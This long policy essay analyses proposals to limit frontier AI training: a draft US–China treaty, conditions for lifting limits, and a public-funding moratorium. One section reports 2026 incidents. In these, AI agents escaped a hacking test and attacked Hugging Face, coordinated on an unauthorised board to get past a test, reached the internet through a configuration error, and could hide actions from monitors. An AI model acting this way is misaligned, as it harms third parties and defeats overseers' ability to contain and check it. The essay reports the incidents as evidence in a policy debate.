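The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European supercomputer JUPITER would reach that limit in about 29 hours at 40% utilisation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Companies could keep running existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. A technical body could permit larger runs for purposes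 such as safety tests or medical technology.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The team estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

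Since better algorithms would weaken these limits, the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments could not "assist, encourage, or share" the prohibited part of this research. The draft's list of banned assistance includes funding, teaching, publishing and providing chips.

The treaty would have no end date. Its executive council, initially the United States and China, could amend it only by consensus, so either country could keep every restriction in force by refusing to agree to a change. Review conferences would meet every three years but could not end the treaty or any of its restrictions themselves.

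Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but only in their explanation, not in the draft articles. The conditions include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored development project. The team thinks meeting these conditions could take decades.

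A country could withdraw from the proposed agreement on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, which would leave it very little hardware for resuming training. After it withdrew, other countries could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

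### What a funding halt leaves out

A public-funding moratorium would cover only one of the kinds of help the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues mention that governments could start restricting research at home by focusing on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Their staged plan for reaching the treaty begins with joint declarations by the United States and China, chip tracking, and research on verification, but it does not include a separate funding halt.

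The treaty needs so much inspection because neither country would stop based only on the other's promise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments enforce the research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated code reviews, lie detectors and sting operations. Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the size of the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

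A government can stop its own funding without finding anyone's chips or waiting for a rival to do the same. It needs to know only what it is paying for, which it can learn from applications, job records and audits. If several governments agreed to halt funding together, they would again face part of the verification problem, because any of them could hide the spending in a classified budget.

The drawback of a funding halt is that it would have a much smaller effect than a ban on frontier research. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A funding halt would leave companies, which own most of the computers, free to continue.

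### Four criteria for ending a limit

Most proposals focus on the restrictions and include little about how to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, is mainly about how such an agreement would end. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the compute used in a training run, while a few countries with much less capacity have stayed out. No signatory can remotely switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would rise in steps as the conditions for lifting it were met, and a high enough cap would in effect end the agreement.

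Finke judges possible lifting conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies work to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent anyone from satisfying it
- verifiability: whether all the signatories can tell that the condition has been met, from evidence they trust
- preservation of sovereignty: whether a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out, since otherwise it may simply break the agreement
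- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. By Finke's reasoning, less fearful governments would give more weight to the other three criteria, making a simple expiry date more attractive.

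| What would end or loosen the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that lead a country to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
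| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions the parties specify later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. It is the only type of condition that Finke grades high on accuracy, but someone still has to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could decide, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its decision. Finke gives the last type of condition no grade for accuracy or verifiability because both depend on what the parties eventually write.

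An absence of incidents is weaker evidence than its medium grade for accuracy suggests. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap would also provide little evidence about the larger models that the cap had prevented.

### The treaties behind the grades

Finke surveys agreements on weapons and the environment for precedents. None has a condition that would end the whole treaty once the danger had passed. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

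| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference on extension | Three months | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
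| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No withdrawals, but Russia admitted to a violation |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | No withdrawals |
| START, 1991 (nuclear weapons) | 15 years | Six months | Ran its full term |
| New START, 2010 (nuclear weapons) | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
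| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States withdrew, rejoined and withdrew again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | No withdrawals, but no nuclear-armed country has joined |

Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but under Article X it is three.

The high grade for the precedent of fixed dates seems too generous, and medium would be fairer. Finke's criterion is whether a condition has worked, not whether treaties often use it, and the record is mixed. A fixed date works well when the parties still want the limit at the end, but it does little to make them want it. START lasted as long as its negotiators intended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an even better example, because its members met after 25 years and chose to keep it. But New START could be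 extended only once, Russia stopped taking part three years before it expired, and no new treaty was ready to replace it.

Finke rates the precedent for an agreement with no lifting condition as medium in the table but low in the text, probably because the category covers two kinds of treaty. Very few treaties lack any provision for withdrawal. The main example is the United Nations Charter, and under the general law of treaties a country can usually leave such an agreement only if all the others consent. The low rating is right for these treaties. But more than half the treaties in the table have no end date and let members withdraw, so the precedent for that form is strong. The MIRI draft formally resembles the treaties that allow withdrawal, though its withdrawal terms are far harsher.

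### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a limit that lasts five years. During that time the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for lifting the limit. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society, and AI systems that escape human control. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

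Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The convention's members were not ready to commit to particular cuts in 1985, so they committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and the parties would postpone only the decision on when to lift them.

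Finke writes that the signatories "may agree" to extend or terminate the limit but does not say what happens if they agree on neither. Since the limit is supposed to end after five years, it would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to resume training would then only need to refuse every proposal, as the supporters of stem-cell funding could in the EU in 2003. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of signatories could be enough, which would make a single refusal less powerful. It is also unclear what would follow the two-year extension.

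A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the new site opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no serious rival outside the agreement.

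### Whether the power to halt will last

All these plans assume that governments will still be able to enforce a limit when they decide they want one. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments may lose this ability if they delay. Barnett also helped write the MIRI treaty, so the paper is not independent support for it.

He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He considers four reversible, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

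His argument about dangerous models rests on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. While no dangerous model exists, governments can watch only the large data centres. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, such as one that can automate AI research, governments would have to watch small clusters too. Deleting the model would not help, because nobody could prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

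Barnett does not think anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, paying for research on monitoring, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and talking to China. He presents these as fairly cheap steps that would keep a later halt possible.

The claims about copying and running models are convincing, but the timing is much more speculative. An argument with no clear deadline is hard to test, since someone could have made it in 2020 and could make it again in 2030. Even if he is wrong about the date, the steps he recommends would be useful to a government that wanted only to slow AI down or to check companies' safety claims.

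A temporary funding halt would do little to preserve the opportunity to limit AI training. Companies would go on improving algorithms and training larger models, so after two years the government might have less power to restrain AI than when the halt began. This is a particular danger if legislators treat the halt as a substitute for tracking chips. Spending some of the saved money on monitoring technology would be more useful, and a moratorium that accidentally cut off research into that technology would make matters worse.

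### Countries that do not sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause together, someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years unless the agreement was enforced worldwide.

The proposed agreement would make staying out unattractive. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries would usually be refused both chips and the machines to make them. Sanctions would come next, with force as a last resort. This could work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but it requires the United States and China to remain on the same side. The threat of force could also start a conflict in which the two countries would refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

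Finke deals with countries outside the agreement by letting signatories leave quickly. A four-month exit would make a nervous government more willing to join, but would give its partners less reason to trust that it would stay. The MIRI treaty's terms for leaving are so harsh that a government might not join.

A funding halt faces the equivalent problem of displacement, because training can move to companies outside the rule, including domestic ones. This does not weaken the complicity argument, which concerns who pays for the training, not how much of it happens.

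### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today and the treaty's limit is 10^24. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, a fixed limit would stop blocking models of that ability before the end of Finke's five years.

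Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would compare models on a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. This avoids having to predict which ability will prove dangerous, but Al Ramiah and colleagues admit they do not yet know which tests to use. They recommend a wide safety margin until testing improves.

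The MIRI treaty would let its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for 30 days or longer if the council approved. But if algorithms kept improving, the limit would eventually have to be low enough to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments should not monitor even if they could. They propose the ban on research for this reason. The ban is the most intrusive part of their plan and also the hardest to enforce, because many of the experiments are small. The best evidence that it could still work is that some important innovations show their full value only in large runs, which are easier to detect.

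A public funder has a simpler task because it reads proposals before paying for them. It could refuse to fund research on training efficiency as well as large training runs, but it would have no influence over the companies that do most of this work.

### The rush at expiry

If developers expect a limit to end on a known date, they could buy chips, build data centres, collect data and test methods in small runs beforehand, then start a very large run as soon as the limit ends. Finke gives this as a reason for grading fixed dates low on accuracy. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to press for an end to the restrictions.

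Ending a halt on training could cause a dangerous jump in scale. At the earlier growth rate of 4.2 times a year, the first training run after a two-year halt could be about 18 times as large as the last one before it. That figure is probably an overestimate, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, though they would still want many to serve their customers. Developers would skip the sizes in between, where they might have noticed new problems while the models were still manageable.

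Finke considers extending the restrictions to cover preparations for larger training runs, though this would make the agreement harder to enforce. The MIRI treaty has no expiry date to prepare for, and its council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The most practical answer is Finke's idea of raising the limit in steps, because it prevents a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Developers could prepare as much as they liked, but their next run would be only somewhat larger than the last.

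A funding halt should produce a much smaller rush when it ends, since private training would have continued. The EU's stem-cell pause ended without a rush of new projects. AI could be somewhat different if a government finished building a large computer during the halt, because a frontier run could be ready to start on it the day the halt ended.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

A consensus that superintelligence would be safe may never form. Some researchers think the safety problem is nearly impossible to solve with current methods, and a few determined dissenters might be enough to prevent a "broad" consensus, depending on who judged whether one existed. Under the MIRI treaty, both the United States and China would also have to agree that the conditions had been met, and the country that was behind when training stopped might prefer never to agree.

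Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a very long halt. They argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a treaty should allow for decades even if leaders later decide that a shorter halt is enough. Their argument is reasonable if the chance of extinction is near the 10% they often mention. It is less reassuring about deadlock, because leaders who decided that a shorter halt was enough would still need the other country's consent.

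Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. The MIRI team replies that early systems may not be capable enough to do it, and that people may not be able to trust the answers of more capable ones. These objections don't rule the approach out, but they are good reasons not to plan a short halt around it.

Finke looks for testable conditions. One possibility is a mathematical proof that a system will not cause certain harms, though many developers consider this infeasible. Another is for researchers to identify all the concepts a model uses and use them to explain its outputs, but nobody has turned that into an agreed test.

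A third option is to pay people to attack a system, and to lift the limit if they fail. In one such trial, described in the paper, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the limit had depended on the first trial alone, it would have ended too early.

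## Whether safety, benefit and democratic deliberation justify a moratorium

The treaties and bills described above would slow frontier AI by forbidding some of the work. A moratorium on public funding would leave private training lawful, so its supporters have to show both that frontier training is dangerous and that withholding public money would do some good.

### The safety argument and the events of 2026

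The safety argument has three premises:

1. Frontier training carries a serious risk of catastrophic harm, because developers cannot yet reliably control the systems they train.
2. Withholding public money would reduce that risk, either directly, by making frontier training smaller or later, or indirectly, by changing how governments and companies behave.
3. The reduction in risk would be worth more than what the public gives up, and no measure of similar cost would do better.

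If all three are true, the government should withhold the money until developers can show that they control their systems.

The events of 2026 mostly concern the first premise. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

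The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, where they tried to work out how to get past a hacking test.

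Because of the reduced safeguards, the breach does not prove that a released model would behave the same way. But it happened before any release, so a rule covering only products on sale would have missed it. A rule about training at least applies early enough. The breach is good evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents, but much weaker evidence that a later system could kill large numbers of people.

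*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in common software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

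The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

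On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. This latest pause did not follow an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and monitoring, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continue. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

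OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also write that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

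By December 2026, the premise that developers cannot reliably control their systems had a lot of support, including from some developers. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the danger of their products, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. But delaying a model costs them money, so their pauses are more convincing than their essays.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. These are objections to a moratorium on development. The first has much less force against a halt to public funding, which would leave Anthropic and its American competitors free to continue. But a funding halt that barely slows them would also do little for safety.

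### How much training a halt would prevent

The direct effect of a halt depends on *s*, the public share of the compute used in frontier training, and *d*, the displacement of public money by other funding:

reduction = s × (1 − d)

If governments pay for a tenth of frontier training and other funders replace 70% of what they withdraw, total training compute falls by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%.

To turn a reduction into a delay, suppose that the compute of frontier runs grows fivefold a year. A run that would have used C operations today uses only (1 − reduction) × C under the halt. After t years of growth it uses (1 − reduction) × C × 5^t, so it gets back to C when 5^t = 1/(1 − reduction). Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

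delay = ln(1/(1 − reduction)) / ln 5

The table applies this to two invented cases.

| | Illustration A: small public share | Illustration B: large public share |
|---|---|---|
| Public share, s | 10% | 50% |
| Displacement, d | 70% | 20% |
| Reduction in training compute | 3% | 40% |
| ln(1/(1 − reduction)) | 0.0305 | 0.511 |
| Divided by ln 5 (1.609) | 0.019 years | 0.317 years |
| Delay | About 7 days | About 116 days |

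The calculation assumes that compute grows at the same rate with or without the halt. A longer halt does not produce a longer delay, because withdrawing the money shrinks every run by the same proportion without slowing growth. If compute grows by a factor of only 4.2 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for 2018 to 2024, the delays rise to about 8 and 130 days.

It also assumes that danger depends on training compute alone, but better algorithms would shorten the delays. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year and the delays would fall to about 4 and 69 days.

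The least realistic assumption is that the cut affects all frontier runs equally. The largest runs set the frontier. If a company pays for the largest run entirely with its own money, a halt in public funding does not delay that run, however much smaller the publicly funded runs become.

Illustration A probably overstates the delay a moratorium would cause. The public share of all AI computing may already have fallen below 10%, and the public share of frontier training is likely smaller still, because companies own the machines that train the largest models. With a public share of 1% and displacement of 50%, the delay is just over a day. Counting tax exemptions as public money would raise *s*, but most companies would pay the tax if they lost the exemption, so *d* would be close to 100%.

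Displacement is harder to estimate. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to UA.News, more than seven times the public money planned for all the EU's gigafactories. Frontier companies have other sources of money, but a European university or start-up may not, so displacement could be low for them. Displacement can also rise over time as other funders step in, as seems to have happened in American stem-cell research.

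In Illustration B, governments pay for half of frontier training. They do not currently pay that much, but they could by joining a large public project. A government that joined could then do much more to slow frontier AI by withdrawing its money, but its funding would first have helped speed up development.

A delay is also more useful if developers spend the time on safety. Anthropic is using its delay of at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That delay is several times as long as the one in illustration A, although it applies to only one company. A developer that loses a public grant has no particular reason to strengthen its safeguards. It may train a smaller model, or cut its safety team to pay for the larger one.

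### Signals, stakes and leverage

If the direct effect is this small, the safety argument has to rest on indirect effects. Supporters could make at least three such arguments.

One argument for a moratorium is that investors, voters and other governments might take the danger more seriously if a government refused to fund frontier training. Such a signal is more credible when the government gives up something to send it, but a government with little money in frontier training gives up little by stopping. Companies might even be relieved if they thought the government had chosen a moratorium instead of regulating them. The signal would be stronger if several governments acted together or if one cancelled a project it badly wanted, such as the gigafactories. Even then, it would matter only if somebody responded. No major laboratory stopped because of the 2023 open letter, so supporters should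 be able to name whose behaviour they expect to change.

A better argument is that public investment gives the state a stake in rapid progress. A government that has guaranteed purchases from a data centre wants it to be busy. If a safety regulator later proposes to stop a training run there, other officials will have to justify spending on an expensive, idle facility. The EU already has this problem, because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models while it promotes the gigafactories. In a well-known precedent, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

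That precedent also suggests the milder remedy of separating the funder from the regulator. A halt would leave the state with other stakes in AI, including tax revenue, jobs and military uses. Another drawback is that officials who never run a large machine may understand it less well. The argument about stakes is still the most persuasive of the indirect arguments, particularly where contracts are unsigned, because a government can avoid acquiring an interest much more easily than it can ignore one it already has.

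Leverage over developers is a better reason to attach conditions to public funding than to stop it. The argument for a moratorium here is that developers who want public money will accept safety rules to get it back. But the largest companies hardly want it, so the government would mostly have leverage over universities and smaller firms, which are not the main source of the danger. A total halt also gives up whatever influence grants provide, as happened with IVF research in the United States.

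Safety justifies a moratorium only if governments pay for a substantial part of frontier training that no one else would fund, or if the halt would change what regulators or companies do. Neither condition holds in the United States today. In Europe, the argument that governments should avoid a stake in AI training is reasonable, though it depends on a prediction about how officials will behave. None of these objections defeats the complicity argument, which is separate from the safety argument.

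### The benefit argument

Someone who thinks frontier AI is perfectly safe could still accept the benefit argument:

1. Public money and computing time spent on frontier training would do less good than the same resources spent on something else.
2. A halt would move the resources to the better use.
3. The government could start funding frontier training later without losing much.

The first premise is easiest to test for computing time. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a hypothetical university project needs 64 chips for 30 days, or about 46,000 chip-hours, the operators could host about 4,700 such projects in place of one large training run. That run would be only about a tenth the size of the largest private ones, according to the earlier extrapolation.

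Private companies will train general-purpose models without public funding, so the benefit of a publicly funded model is only what it adds to theirs, such as openness, better support for smaller languages or independence from foreign suppliers. These additions may be valuable, but a government can get some of them more cheaply by adapting an existing open model.

Against this, a halt has costs of its own, and they vary a good deal:

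- **University access.** Most academic work is far below any likely threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that no academic group could raise the money for future frontier runs, so few researchers would lose a run they could otherwise have done. They would lose more if the halt stopped a government from building a machine that they would have shared.
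- **Science.** Companies may have little reason to train a large model of proteins or fusion plasma, so displacement would be low and the loss could last as long as the halt.
- **Independent safety research.** Much of this work examines models that somebody else has trained. Some of it needs new training runs, for instance to find out when a dangerous tendency first appears. Researchers can often do this with smaller models, although they cannot be sure that the results will hold for larger ones.
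- **Competition with large firms.** A public model could give hospitals and small companies an alternative to a few suppliers. It does not have to be the best model in the world to be useful.

For people who support public computing, the loss of competition is the most serious drawback of a moratorium. How much competition would be lost depends on whether governments could keep up with the frontier. Belfield thought a frontier run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, which is more than 600 times what a larger gigafactory, at its planned minimum size, could complete in 90 days. With budgets close to present levels, a public competitor would have to offer good, open models some way behind the frontier. A moratorium with a high enough compute threshold would still allow this strategy.

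The premise that a halt moves resources to a better use holds almost automatically for machine time, because the operator can give the hours to the next person in the queue. It is less reliable for money. An agency with a general budget for AI research can choose other projects, but money from a cancelled building grant may go back to the finance ministry and pay for something unrelated to AI, or reduce a deficit. The funding should therefore be compared with whatever the government would actually do with the money instead.

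The delay formula applies to benefits as well as dangers. Amodei went into AI because he hoped it would speed up the search for treatments for disease. If a halt delays frontier AI by seven days, any treatment that depends on frontier AI also arrives about seven days later. Supporters of a moratorium cannot claim that it would have a large effect on safety but a negligible effect on medicine, unless they mean that developers would use the time to make the same models safer. Opponents who expect no effect on safety are also inconsistent if they warn of great losses from the delay.

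If other projects are better, a well-run agency can choose them without a moratorium. A halt is worthwhile on this ground only if something is distorting the choice, such as ministers' fondness for prestigious machines, or if officials need time to compare the options before signing multi-year contracts. The benefit ground is strongest for the gigafactories, because their customers are uncertain and their contracts are unsigned.

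### The case for a public frontier project

Some people who worry about safety want governments to spend much more on frontier training. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would carry out frontier runs at facilities with extensive security. Such a partnership could be "more legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, and less prone to misuse" than projects led by large companies or a single country. It would start with a pilot, expand depending on the results, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

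This proposal shares the first premise of the safety argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. Private money will pay for frontier training anyway, so on this view a responsible government should get involved and improve how it happens. Belfield expects companies and countries to take part because the partnership would give them access to advanced chips.

Absorbing the other projects is the most important step for safety. A joint project that replaced several competing ones could slow down without losing a race. If it were added to them instead, it would be one more competitor, and a publicly funded one. The pilot comes before this step, so the first public money would increase frontier training with no guarantee that any private training would stop. China may also regard an "allied" project led by the United States as adversarial, whatever its members intend.

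If the pilot exceeded the threshold, a two-year moratorium would block it but might not delay the whole plan much. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, and governments could negotiate the terms during a halt. An agreement that would reduce competition would be a good reason to end the moratorium early. Without one, the prospect of a better project is a weak reason to fund an ordinary run now.

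### The deliberation argument

The deliberation argument does not depend on whether frontier AI turns out to be good or bad:

1. The development of frontier AI could change everyone's life, so citizens and their representatives should decide whether and how fast it advances.
2. They have not yet done so.
3. Public spending on frontier training commits the state before they decide.
4. A temporary halt would avoid that commitment and give them time to decide.

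Even developers say they accept the first premise. In a proposal for federal AI law published in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) adds that policymakers need the capacity to develop their own policies. If they only ratified what companies proposed, the process would not be democratic in the sense OpenAI claims to want.

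*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but thinks the industry should not regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and would also benefit if they did.

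The second premise is largely true in the United States. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has mostly stalled, though the new Congress could change this.

The third premise is true of public spending, but companies also commit the future when they train models and put up buildings, and a funding halt does not stop them. When the halt ended, citizens could still decide whether the state should pay for frontier training, but private developers might already have settled much of the larger question. The argument therefore supports a halt while people decide about public money, but it does not show that a halt would give them control over the pace of AI.

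### Polls and a citizens' panel

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64% of American adults described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

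In an autumn poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But 50% said its effect on them personally was good, and 49% said it was bad. A third saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

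None of these questions concerns public funding. Someone who says AI is developing too fast might want a ban, stricter tests or a publicly owned competitor to the large companies, and these require very different amounts of public money. The AP-NORC question about government priorities also lets people call every priority important without choosing among them. A more useful question would be: "Should the government stop paying to train the most powerful AI models for two years, while companies remain free to train them with their own money?" Pollsters could ask half the sample a version that mentions the loss of some scientific projects, to see how much this changes the answers.

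Poll respondents may also have formed their opinions in a few seconds. Citizens' assemblies try to correct for this by giving a small, randomly chosen group time and expert advice before asking for its recommendations. Belgium held such a panel in early 2024, when it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty people met over three weekends and made recommendations on Europe's approach to AI. The panel considered AI in general, so its recommendations offer little guidance on whether to fund frontier training. But the example suggests that a panel can finish within a few months, well inside a two-year halt.

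A citizens' panel of sixty people has no authority to spend or withhold public money, and its conclusions may depend on which experts the organisers invite. Its best use is to give legislators a considered public view before they vote. Nobody seems to have asked such a panel about a moratorium on funding frontier AI training.

### Whether budget votes are enough

One objection to a moratorium for democratic deliberation is that legislatures already deliberate when they vote on budgets. Elected representatives decide what to fund, and the public can object to their choices or vote them out. On this view, halting funding for more deliberation implies that the legislature's earlier decision did not count.

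This objection is fairly strong for the gigafactories, because the ministers who approved them explicitly had frontier models in mind. A supporter of the moratorium who thinks the ministers decided wrongly should say so rather than claim that nobody considered the question.

It is weaker where the decision is a small part of a larger measure. A legislator who votes for a spending law covering a whole department may never have considered whether its computers should train frontier models. An agency can also move from small scientific models to much larger ones without asking for a new vote. Legislators who voted in 2024 or early 2026 did not take account of the July breach or the companies' own pauses. A legislature may reasonably reopen a decision when the facts have changed this much.

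A separate vote on frontier training is the least disruptive way to allow deliberation. If legislators can hold one before any contract is signed, they do not need a moratorium. A halt makes sense if funding would otherwise begin before they could vote, and if they have named who will advise them and on what question. Without those advisers and that question, funding may stop without any deliberation taking place, as it did when American health secretaries did not appoint their ethics board. Supporters must also be prepared to end the halt if the public decides that it wants the government to fund frontier AI; otherwise, deliberation is not their real reason for it.

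### Paying only under safety conditions

A government that accepts some of these arguments has milder options than a moratorium, such as funding frontier training only when the developer meets safety conditions, or setting aside part of the money for safety research.

| | Moratorium | Funding under conditions | Reserved safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training that stops | Publicly funded runs that nobody else pays for | Runs whose developers refuse or fail the conditions, unless others pay | Usually none |
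| Possible gain in safety | The state avoids a stake in rapid progress | Better precautions in the runs it helps to fund | More independent research |
| Main weakness | Little influence over private training | Weak or impossible conditions | The money may go to ordinary AI research under another name |

Conditions on public funding can cover more training than the funding pays for. If the public share of a gigafactory's computing equipment is 34%, each public euro accompanies nearly two private ones, and the government could require the whole site to follow its conditions. A private consortium might refuse, but it would then have to replace the public share of the funding.

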